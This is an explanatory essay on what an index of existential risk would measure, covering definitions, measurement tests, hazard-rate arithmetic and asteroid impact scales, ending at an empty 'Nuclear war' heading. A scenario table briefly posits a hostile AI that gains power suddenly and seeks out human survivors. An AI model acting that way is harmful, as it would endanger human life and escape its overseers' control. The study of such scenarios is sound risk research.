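# Constructing an index of existential risk: what it would have to measure and why none is accepted

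## Existential risk and what an index of it would be

Existential risk is the probability that humanity, within a stated period, suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction, or a collapse or loss of prospects from which it never recovers. People also use the phrase for the dangers themselves, such as nuclear war. An index of existential risk would be a published figure, recalculated repeatedly by a fixed rule, that showed whether the probability was rising or falling. No such index is generally accepted. Organisations publish clocks, colour scales, country rankings and expert estimates that resemble one, and in 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring a regular assessment.

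Human extinction became a practical worry for scientists after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave it a plausible mechanism. A research field formed only in the early 2000s. Researchers study natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the human-made dangers of nuclear war, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and extreme climate change.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

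The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its usual definition in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either, though Bostrom did not think such events minor.

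A thought experiment by another philosopher, Derek Parfit, explains why anyone would draw the line there. Bostrom (2012) quotes it at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years of history ahead of them.

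Extinction is only one of the four kinds of existential catastrophe that Bostrom lists. In the other three, humanity survives without ever reaching the technological capacity open to it, reaches that capacity in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in a good form and then ruins what it has built. An outside observer could easily recognise extinction, but recognising the other outcomes requires a judgement about what humanity might have become. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this judgement rests on utilitarian and transhumanist values that most people do not hold. Congress avoided the problem in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* by defining only outcomes that result in human extinction as existential.

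The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction is therefore a catastrophe only if it comes early. A probability of extinction also means nothing without a horizon, the period to which it applies, because with no time limit the probability is one.

Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk, because it covers worldwide disasters whether or not humanity could recover from them. Writers disagree about how bad a disaster must be to qualify. ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* sets the threshold at death or serious harm to more than a tenth of the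 world's population, which today would be over 800 million people, about 80 times the number of deaths in the first threshold.

The difference matters for an index because it determines whether there is a record to work from. Global catastrophes, which meet the lower threshold, have already happened. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) count the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines among them, and note that heart and circulatory disease kills more than 20 million people every year without anyone calling it a global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe has never happened. It is also hard to predict which disasters would become one. Willis and colleagues have only low confidence in researchers' understanding of how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation, or how a collapse leads to extinction.

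### What makes a figure an index

The consumer price index is the most familiar example of an index. A statistical office chooses a basket of goods and services, collects their prices every month, and weights each price by the item's share of household spending. Suppose households spend 50 percent of their money on rent, 30 percent on food and 20 percent on fuel. Over a year, rent rises by 4 percent and food by 10 percent, while fuel falls by 5 percent. The weighted changes are 2, 3 and minus 1, which add up to 4, so anyone using the same prices and weights will find that the index has risen from 100 to 104.

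An indicator is a single observable quantity that serves as a sign of something larger, such as the price of bread or the number of nuclear warheads in the world. A composite index rescales many indicators to a common range, gives each a weight, and combines them. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index*, for example, combines 109 indicators to score 163 countries.

A single estimate of existential risk differs from an index. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that people who had looked into the matter typically put total existential risk at 10 to 20 percent for the century. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, but these came from different people using different methods, so they do not form a series. If one author says 10 percent in 2005 and another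 says 17 percent in 2020, the world may have become more dangerous, or the second author may be more pessimistic. A warning symbol such as the Doomsday Clock, whose hands a panel of experts moves by judgement, comes out regularly, but no fixed rule connects its position to a probability.

A consumer price index combines prices that collectors read in shops with weights taken from household spending. No one can directly observe the probability of extinction, and no comparable spending data show how much a thousand warheads should count against a new pathogen laboratory. An index of existential risk would therefore need a risk model, meaning a rule or causal account that turns indicator readings into a probability of catastrophe, and most of the difficulty lies in that model.

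### Who wants one, and how exact it would have to be

Congress has come closest to commissioning such an index, and it plainly wanted to know both the level of risk and its direction. The 2022 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. Each report must contain expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences kept separate, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten, "both qualitatively and quantitatively". The law prescribes no method, so the second report may not be comparable with the first, and an index updated every ten years would be slow to show changes in risk.

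Willis and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, wrote the assessment for the department and the federal emergency agency. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably continue to increase. They chose not to centre their work on probabilities because the evidence for several of the dangers is too thin, and because the six dangers they studied arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The estimates they found for nuclear war in this century ranged from negligible to over 80 percent. Their position is reasonable, but a conclusion about the overall trend still needs some sense of quantity. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall while other risks rose, so someone had to judge, if only roughly, that the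 rises outweighed any falls.

Others want an index for ranking dangers. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, called for a standard, easily understood tool for communicating and prioritising them. Beard and colleagues make a stronger case for numbers. They argue that quantities are needed to decide which research and precautions come first, and to judge measures that reduce one danger while adding to another, as can happen with technologies that have both peaceful and destructive uses. An index might also show whether a policy had worked, help citizens hold a government to account, or give people who disagree about which dangers are real a common figure to argue over. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cautions that experts' probabilities of catastrophe from AI are often best guesses, and that policymakers can ask for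 things other than probabilities.

How accurate the figure must be depends on how people use it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three purposes of probability claims: predicting catastrophes, prioritising between them, and coordinating the people who work on them. Prediction requires the most accuracy. An official weighing a programme's cost against its expected benefit needs to know the actual level of risk, because a benefit calculated from a risk of one in a thousand is a thousand times too high if the true risk is one in a million.

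Setting priorities requires only a ranking of risks, and even very uncertain estimates can sometimes provide one. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that puts the yearly chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at one in ten million. They also cite one that puts the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom, but even the bottom is a hundred times the asteroid figure, so there is little doubt that the war is likelier. Ranking the two as existential risks is harder because a nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that it is unlikely to do so directly. If fewer than one such war in a hundred ended the species, then at the low end of the range the asteroid would be the greater existential risk.

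Ranking existential risks by probability also assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defends this assumption by arguing that the difference between permanent collapse and extinction is small compared with how far both fall short of a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. Rowe and Beard observe that ranking by severity alone does not help, since one extinction is presumably as bad as another.

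Coordination requires still less. Groups that cannot agree on a probability may agree on an upper or lower bound, which may be enough for them to treat a danger as serious and work on it. Problems arise when a figure produced for one use is put to another, as when a number good enough for a speech ends up in a budget. Rowe and Beard distinguish claims made "in context", to decide how much to spend against a danger, from claims made "out of context", for instance to draw attention to an issue or to help economists decide how heavily to discount the future. Ranges can be misused too, because policymakers and journalists tend to turn them into single values. For the nuclear range above, the ordinary midpoint is about 3.5 percent a year, while the geometric midpoint, which treats each tenfold step alike, is about 0.08 percent, some forty times lower.

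Unlike these uses, judging a policy requires an index to measure change accurately. If the true risk is 2 percent and the index reads 1 percent, a treaty that halves the risk should bring the index down to 0.5 percent. Both readings are wrong, but the index correctly shows that the risk halved. An index with a steady error can therefore be worthless to an insurer but good for tracking progress. It can track progress reliably only while the error stays steady, which is hard to check when nobody knows the true risk.

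### Six tests of a measure

An index can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to name each kind of failure separately.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the number of nuclear warheads fell from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. He nevertheless reports concern that the risk of nuclear war remains high, because tensions between nuclear powers have grown, treaties have lapsed and new technology may upset the strategic balance. Even an accurate warhead count is a poor measure of nuclear risk, because it leaves out most of what would start a war.

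*Predictive validity* is agreement between an index's readings and what later happens. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2020) says that composite indices seldom face this test, because no one can normally measure directly the performance they are supposed to reflect. It names the Global Health Security Index as a possible exception. That index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, and within months there was a pandemic to compare the scores with. Researchers cannot expect a similar chance to test an index of existential risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that theories about the end of the world cannot be verified by experiment, or at least "not more than once". Beard and colleagues also point out that an alarming assessment may prompt people to act, which could make the assessment look wrong.

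A measure has *reliability* if different people who apply the same method get the same reading. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who estimated the danger that experiments which alter influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and the containment measures then fail, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A shared formula does not ensure reliability when each user has to supply the inputs by judgement. A reliable measure can also lack validity. Careful analysts can agree closely on the warhead count, for example, and still be measuring the wrong thing.

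*Comparability over time* means that a score of 40 represents the same amount of risk this year as it did ten years ago. Between its 2022 and 2025/2026 editions, the Global Governance Forum expanded its index from 118 countries to 163 and from 85 indicators to 109, and made health a separate category. These changes may all be improvements, but if a country's score differs between the editions, the cause may be a change in the country or in the method. The only way to tell is to recalculate the old edition using the new method. An index of existential risk would have this problem constantly, because new dangers appear and any sound method would have to add them.

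A good measure should also have *sensitivity to real change*, meaning that it changes when the danger does, and only then. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a fall in the risk itself from a fall in the estimate of it. Efforts to limit climate change have made the world safer by bringing emissions below where they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures will respond less strongly to emissions than people had feared, which lowered the estimated risk without altering the climate. Bostrom would count both as falls in risk, because he understands the probability as what an ideally reasonable observer would believe on the available evidence. For a government that wants to know whether its policy worked, only the cut in emissions should count. Statisticians can partly solve this problem by revising earlier readings whenever knowledge improves, as they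 do with national income. The new evidence then lowers the whole series, including past years, and the effect of the policy remains visible.

The last test, *resistance to manipulation*, gets harder to pass as the index becomes more influential. Once officials are held accountable for a figure, they have a reason to improve it by the easiest means available. A state judged on its number of warheads can build fewer and more powerful ones. The Global Health Security Index relies entirely on open-source information, so on at least some questions a health ministry could raise its country's score by publishing a plan that nobody had rehearsed.

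## The quantity to be measured: which catastrophe, over what time, given what policy

These tests cannot start until the makers of an index specify which probability they want to measure. "The level of existential risk" could mean the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if governments change nothing. It could also mean the chance that humanity permanently loses its prospects this century, allowing for whatever governments do in response. The two figures can differ widely, and one can rise while the other falls.

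### Which events count

Extinction is the simplest event to count. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) recommends speaking of extinction risk wherever the term will serve, because everyone understands it. A few borderline cases remain. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or gave way to one just as intelligent and capable of feeling, its disappearance need not be a disaster. Greaves therefore redefines the event as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. People can estimate the probability of this event even if they disagree about how bad it would be. Greaves notes that extinction is not enormously bad under some theories of population ethics, and some people think that other species would gain more from it than humans would lose.

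An index of extinction would miss outcomes that look about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins farming for decades and everyone dies. An index of extinction would count only the eruption as the catastrophe, although humanity had lost nearly everything when the regime took power.

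Bostrom's definition also counts a permanent loss of potential, so it dates the catastrophe to the takeover. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the collapse as one that leaves people foraging on a ruined planet for ever, and the dystopia as "a world in chains".

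The word "potential" is hard to apply if the tyranny could fall. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of falling. Greaves considers the view that humanity's potential is the best future still open to it. On this view, the takeover destroyed no potential, because that future is still open, and so it was not a catastrophe, which is hard to accept. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that calling it a catastrophe is also awkward, because if people do escape, the loss was not permanent.

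Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, while extinction and life under a repressive global regime are both worth 0. If everyone was sure of freedom before the regime took over, and the takeover leaves a 1 percent chance of escape, expected value falls from 100 to 1. If the regime later eliminates that chance, expected value falls to 0, and humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value returns to 100, an event they call an existential eucatastrophe.

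This definition handles the tyranny well, but an index would also need a threshold for "large fraction", and no evidence could settle which one to use. Greaves suggests 90 percent and says that 50 percent would also be reasonable. A regime with a 30 percent chance of falling destroys 70 percent of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at the 90 percent threshold.

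The definitions divide differently over a collapse followed by recovery after 5,000 years. Neither Bostrom nor Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe, because humanity survives and its loss of potential is not permanent, though some 200 generations would live before the recovery. Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends on how likely recovery was at the time of the collapse. If recovery was nearly certain, the main long-run loss is the delay. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, and 5,000 years is half a percent of that. If recovery had only a one-in-ten chance, the collapse destroyed nine tenths of expected value and was an existential catastrophe, even though civilisation later recovered. An index that included unrecoverable collapse would therefore need a forecast of recovery over thousands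 of years.

An index would also have to specify whose probabilities it uses. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, a fact known only to the dictators' inner circle. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful rebellion. When the secret gets out, informed estimates of humanity's prospects fall sharply, but the catastrophe happened years earlier. Greaves prefers to judge an event by what it would cause rather than what it would reveal, so the discovery does not count as a separate catastrophe. An index that followed this approach would have to revise its earlier readings once the secret was known.

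The practical course is to publish extinction separately from the other outcomes, because those depend on contested values, as Cremer and Kemp complain, and on guesses about recovery. Even then, the categories need careful definitions. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online commentary, points out that it is unclear whether Ord's figure for "unaligned" AI covers systems that faithfully serve a malicious ruler. Ord lists dystopian scenarios under another heading, so a permanent tyranny built on AI could be counted in either figure, or both.

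### When the catastrophe happens

An index also needs a date for each catastrophe. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when people lose the ability to prevent it. For an asteroid, that could be the last day on which launching a deflection mission or starting to stockpile food would have helped. Warming that will end civilisation in 300 years counts in the year it becomes unstoppable. This is the right date for policy, though the index can then count a catastrophe long before anyone dies of it.

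The hazard rate, written h(t), describes how dangerous each moment is. If no catastrophe has happened by time t, the probability of one in the next short interval is h(t) multiplied by the interval's length. To survive a century, humanity has to survive every short interval in it, so the chances of surviving them multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

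where S(t) is the probability of surviving from now until time t. The integral is the area under the hazard curve, or the total hazard that humanity has to live through. The risk over the whole period is 1 − S(t).

Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at one in six. The chance of survival is then 5/6, so the total hazard is −ln(5/6), or 0.182. If every year is equally dangerous, the hazard rate is about 0.18 percent a year. Dividing one sixth by 100 gives 0.167 percent, which is slightly too low because humanity faces the later years only if it has survived the earlier ones.

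In a second hypothetical world, the same total hazard falls entirely in the five years from 2058 to 2062, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives then. The hazard rate is about 3.6 percent a year in those five years, twenty times the steady rate, and zero in all other years. The table gives the probability of catastrophe as of the start of several years, assuming humanity has survived until then and the steady danger continues beyond the first century.

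| Start of year | Steady danger: next year | Steady danger: next 100 years | Five dangerous years: next year | Five dangerous years: next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.18% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 2058 | 0.18% | 16.7% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2060 | 0.18% | 16.7% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| 2063 | 0.18% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

In 2027, an index of risk over the next hundred years has the same value for both worlds, while an index of risk over the coming year is zero for the second. By 2060, the second world's yearly figure is at its peak, but its hundred-year figure has fallen by more than a third because two of the dangerous years have passed.

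Intermediate horizons can distort the trend in risk. Congress asked for the risk over the next 30 years. In the second world, that figure would be zero in 2027, then climb from 3.6 percent at the start of 2029 to 16.7 percent at the start of 2033, only because the 30-year window had moved forward to include more of the dangerous years. A fixed end date distorts the trend in the other direction. With the steady hazard, the risk of catastrophe before the end of 2100 is 12.6 percent at the start of 2027 and 11.0 percent ten years later, though the world has become no safer. An index that gave a separate hazard for each coming decade would avoid both problems, but it would no longer be a single number.

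Scientists have confused time horizons in assessing a real risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create a particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Dar and colleagues argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over the planned ten years of experiments. They added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that their bound did not support this claim. Five hundred million years contain 50 million ten-year runs, so the bound allows a total hazard of 1, which is a 63 percent chance of destroying the planet.

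Over a long enough time, even a small hazard makes catastrophe almost certain if it never falls. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which risk is low and stays low. According to the EA Forum post *what is existential security*, the yearly risk must either keep trending downwards or be extremely low and roughly stable. If the total hazard started at 0.182 in the first century and halved every century after that, it would add up to only 0.365 over all future time, and humanity would have a 69 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

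The value of reducing this century's risk also depends on what happens in later centuries. Riley Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, whose simplest model gives equal value to every century that humanity survives. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and halving the risk in this century alone raises that to four and a half. If the risk instead drops to 0.1 percent per century after this one, the same halving raises the expected number from 800 to 900. In both cases, an index of this century's risk would fall from 20 to 10 percent.

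Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by safety. A reader of Harris's summary objected that Thorstad addressed only in a footnote the idea that advanced AI might end the danger, which the reader considered the main reason to believe in a time of perils.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from transition risks, which come with passing through a change. Asteroids are a state risk because a hit becomes more likely the longer humanity lives on one planet without a way to deflect them. Large nuclear arsenals on alert are another. A transition risk does not build up over time in this way. For example, before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Kent reports that an analysis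 by Konopinski and colleagues fairly definitively ruled this out. Had the danger been real, the first test would have caused the catastrophe within moments, and delaying it by a year would have helped only if the physicists had used the time to check their calculations.

A society can therefore lower its total state risk by developing technology faster and its transition risk by taking more care. These aims can conflict when the same technological progress ends one risk and brings on the other. Suppose a society needs 100 years to develop the technology that will make it safe. Until then it faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, and it must also run ten experiments, each with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Spread over the century, the experiments add 0.05 percent a year, so the yearly hazard is 0.15 percent and the total risk is 13.9 percent. If the society moves twice as fast, the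 experiments add 0.1 percent a year and the yearly hazard rises to 0.2 percent, but the total risk falls to 9.5 percent because the society faces the state risk for only 50 years. An index of yearly hazard would rise by a third even though the society had become more likely to reach safety.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this idea in an economic model. They find that speeding up all technological development may raise the risk per period in the short run but tends to lower the chance that a human-made catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The other is that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, so risk may first rise with wealth and then fall. In the 2025 version, they stress that halting technological development is not safe if any risky technology already exists.

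The result holds only if moving faster does not make the experiments much more dangerous. In the example above, the advantage of speed disappears if moving twice as fast doubles the danger of each experiment to 1 percent. In a passage that 2PM's business essay *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that too much speed can raise total risk, but maintain that the safest rate of growth is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Thorstad was sceptical of an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad objected that the model tied risk to consumption when technology plausibly drives the worst dangers, and that real societies may not follow the model's recommended spending on safety.

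A yearly rate is a natural unit for a state risk. A transition risk needs both the chance that the transition goes wrong and its likely date. Merging them into one number hides which one has changed. If experts decided that a dangerous technology would arrive in 2035 instead of 2060, the estimated risk over the next decade would jump, even though nobody had learned anything new about how dangerous the technology was.

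### What people do in response

Ord's one-in-six figure is an all-things-considered risk, so it allows for the likelihood that humanity will recognise the dangers and act. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure would be about one in three under "business as usual", meaning that people go on mostly ignoring the risks. His estimate thus doubles under present policy, although the evidence and the definition of catastrophe stay the same.

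Present policy is hard to define. If a government's spending on vaccine research has grown by 5 percent a year, business as usual could mean that the budget stays where it is or that it keeps growing. Ord gave this vagueness as his reason for preferring the all-things-considered figure, a best guess at what will happen. Beard and colleagues instead assume that people will keep working to reduce a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates future danger because it leaves out new technology and better government, though economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

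An all-things-considered index is especially vulnerable to being made wrong by its own publication, because an alarming figure may prompt people to act. Suppose the risk is 30 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they sign a treaty, and that their chance of signing rises evenly from zero when the published figure is zero to certainty when it is 30 percent. If the index reads 30 percent, governments sign and the true risk is 10 percent. If it reads 10 percent, they have only a one-in-three chance of signing, and the true risk is about 23 percent. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 18 percent, which gives the treaty a 60 percent chance. To find it, the forecasters would need to know how governments respond to the index.

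An estimate of the risk under present policy does not have this problem, because it describes how likely the catastrophe is if policy does not change. If governments respond to an estimate of 30 percent by signing the treaty, and so avoid the catastrophe, that does not make the estimate wrong.

Climate scientists often publish a separate conditional figure for each of several emissions paths. Readers can mistake one of these figures for a forecast. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord notes that many of the direst climate predictions are based on the highest of the four original paths, and that the world is now heading for somewhere between the lowest two.

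Which version an index should use depends on who will read it. An economist deciding how heavily to discount the future needs the all-things-considered risk, because the discount depends on how likely people are to be there. That figure can mislead an official deciding whether to support the treaty. The 18 percent estimate is based on the assumption that officials will probably act, and if they find it reassuring and do nothing, the risk is 30 percent. The official should compare the risk under present policy with the risk under the treaty. Ord made a similar point to Wiblin and colleagues, suggesting that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure because it is closer to the amount of risk that humanity could remove through a serious, well-organized effort.

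Present policy is also the better basis for judging governments afterwards. If they sign the treaty, the present-policy figure falls from 30 percent to 10, which is the treaty's full effect. The all-things-considered figure falls only from 18 to 10, because forecasters had already lowered it in expectation of a treaty. If the talks fail for good, the all-things-considered figure rises to 30 percent, while the present-policy figure stays at 30.

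## From observable data to risk: asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI

Once the makers of an index have chosen which probability to measure, they need indicators and a risk model. Astronomers have a good model for asteroids. Researchers who study nuclear war and engineered pathogens have simple formulas but disagree about the numbers to put in them. There is no agreed formula for artificial intelligence. The four dangers would still pass through much the same stages before causing a catastrophe, and each stage requires its own data.

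### How a catastrophe unfolds

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three components: a threat pushes a critical system, such as the food supply, past its safe limits; something spreads the damage around the world; and people fail to prevent or limit it. If nobody could deflect a large asteroid heading for Earth, the impact would spread dust through the atmosphere, which could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. A crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe, because nothing spreads the damage to the rest of the world.

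One measurement can help assess several dangers. An asteroid impact, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could darken the sky, so the amount of food the world could produce without normal sunlight matters for all three. Failures of prevention are harder to tabulate. Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios by the systems they damage and the way they spread, but left out prevention failures because each scenario divides into many, depending on what failed. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected veterinary checks requires different data from one that starts with a laboratory accident.

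Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), give each stage a probability:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global despite people's response, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 10 percent over a century, g is 20 percent and e is 1 percent, the probability of extinction is 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. The table shows four of their example scenarios.

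| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Naturally | The first blow is already global | Dust stops farming for years |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | By accident | A few people can launch a large arsenal | Smoke causes a nuclear winter |
| Engineered pandemic | Terrorists release a virus | The infection spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they live |
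| Hostile AI | Developers do not foresee the danger | One technical advance greatly increases its power | The AI seeks out survivors |

There is less evidence for each later stage. False alarms and laboratory infections are on record, and some past pandemics and wars spread across the world, but no one has ever observed the last stage.

The three probabilities also depend on one another, because g describes a world in which prevention has already failed, and whatever caused prevention to fail may also have weakened the second defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this on a small scale with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion ended the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Multiplying the normal failure rates of the two airports'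 precautions would have greatly underestimated the chance of that collision.

### Asteroids

Astronomers rate the danger from individual asteroids on two scales. The Torino scale, which astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created in 1999, is for the public. It runs in whole numbers from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and the damage it would do. NASA's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* defines level 3 as at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and level 10 as a certain collision that could threaten civilisation.

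Wording caused as much trouble as arithmetic. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers revised the Torino scale to avoid needless alarm after five years of controversial warnings about unlikely collisions. Level 1, which had covered "events meriting careful monitoring" according to the encyclopedia article *Torino scale*, is called "normal" on the revised scale.

Specialists wanted a finer measure. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, pointed out that the Torino scale gives the same score to a collision 90 days away and one 90 years away. They proposed the Palermo scale, which compares the probability of a particular collision with the probability that some other object of at least equal energy will hit the Earth in the meantime:

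P = log₁₀[PI / (fB × ΔT)]

PI is the probability of the impact, ΔT is the number of years until it would happen, and fB is the background rate, the yearly frequency of impacts with at least as much energy. Chesley and colleagues set fB at 0.03 × E^(−4/5), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. The rate is based largely on the Moon's crater record. A score of 0 means the collision is as likely as a random one of that size or larger. Each point on the scale is a factor of ten, so a score of −2 means it is a hundred times less likely.

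Astronomers applied both scales to asteroid 2024 YR4, which they discovered in December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, and an impact would have released 7.7 megatons of energy (Astronomy, *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*). The formula gives a background rate of 0.0059 a year for that energy, or about one impact in 170 years. On 18 February 2025 the possible collision was 7.84 years away, so the background probability over that time was 4.6 percent. The estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would hit was 3.1 percent, the highest NASA has recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). Dividing 3.1 by 4.6 gives 0.67, whose logarithm is −0.17, close to the published score of −0.18.

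The table follows the asteroid's ratings. The last two Palermo scores come from the formula.

| Date | Probability of impact in 2032 | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.096% | 1 | −1.73 |
| 24 January 2025 | 0.91% | 1 | −0.69 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 3 | −0.51 |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1 | −1.2 |
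| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 | −3.1 |

Between 24 and 27 January the probability of impact rose by about a third. The Palermo score hardly changed, but the Torino rating rose from 1 to 3 because the probability had passed 1 percent. A scale with few levels is easy to explain but shows gradual change poorly.

The asteroid's course did not change. Early observations left a wide band of possible positions for it on 22 December 2032, and that band included the Earth. From 22 January to 18 February, the band shrank from about 3.4 million kilometres on either side of the best estimate to less than half a million. The Earth filled a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rose. Further observations then moved the band off the Earth, and the probability fell sharply. Richard Binzel, who devised the Torino scale, told reporters that the true probability is either zero or one, and that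 "any number in between is just the space of your uncertainty", according to Smithsonian Magazine. An index of existential risk that reacted this way to a much larger asteroid would rise and fall within weeks even though the asteroid's course had stayed the same.

Astronomers accept these scales because they can check the inputs. They know the laws that govern orbits, and separate teams get similar answers from the same observations. NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1 percent and the European Space Agency's (ESA) at 2.8 percent, CBS News reported. More observations usually settle whether an object will hit. In 2002, Chesley and colleagues listed eight objects whose energy multiplied by their probability of impact came to more than 10 kilotons, the scale of a nuclear bomb. By then, astronomers had ruled out seven and lost track of the eighth. In February 2026, the James Webb Space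 Telescope ruled out a remaining 4 percent chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Publishing a warning also has no effect on an asteroid's path, whereas it might change what a government does.

Even estimates of asteroid risk are imprecise. Chesley and colleagues warned that a computed impact probability could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error is generally much smaller. They could estimate the mass of most near-Earth asteroids only to within a factor of about two.

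Neither scale measures existential risk. Each rating concerns one known object, and an object like 2024 YR4 could destroy a city but not humanity. Chesley and colleagues suggested adding up the ratios PI / (fB × ΔT) for all known objects to measure their combined danger. For all asteroids and comets, including undiscovered ones, the sum should in theory be exactly 1, because it compares the population with itself. It therefore could not be used to tell whether the total danger had changed.

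An index would have to include the risk from large objects that astronomers have not yet found. Suppose an extinction-level impact happens once in ten million years on average, and surveys have found 95 percent of the objects large enough to cause one and ruled out a collision with any of them this century. The remaining risk is then one in 200 million a year. Chesley and colleagues rejected this quantity as a reference for the Palermo scale because it falls as surveys progress, but an index should reflect that fall. The data for it already exist. In an interview with Michigan Public (2025), NASA's Paul Chodas said that astronomers had found most of the really big near-Earth objects and about 45 percent of those at least 140 metres wide, against Congress's target of 90 percent by 2020.

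### Nuclear war

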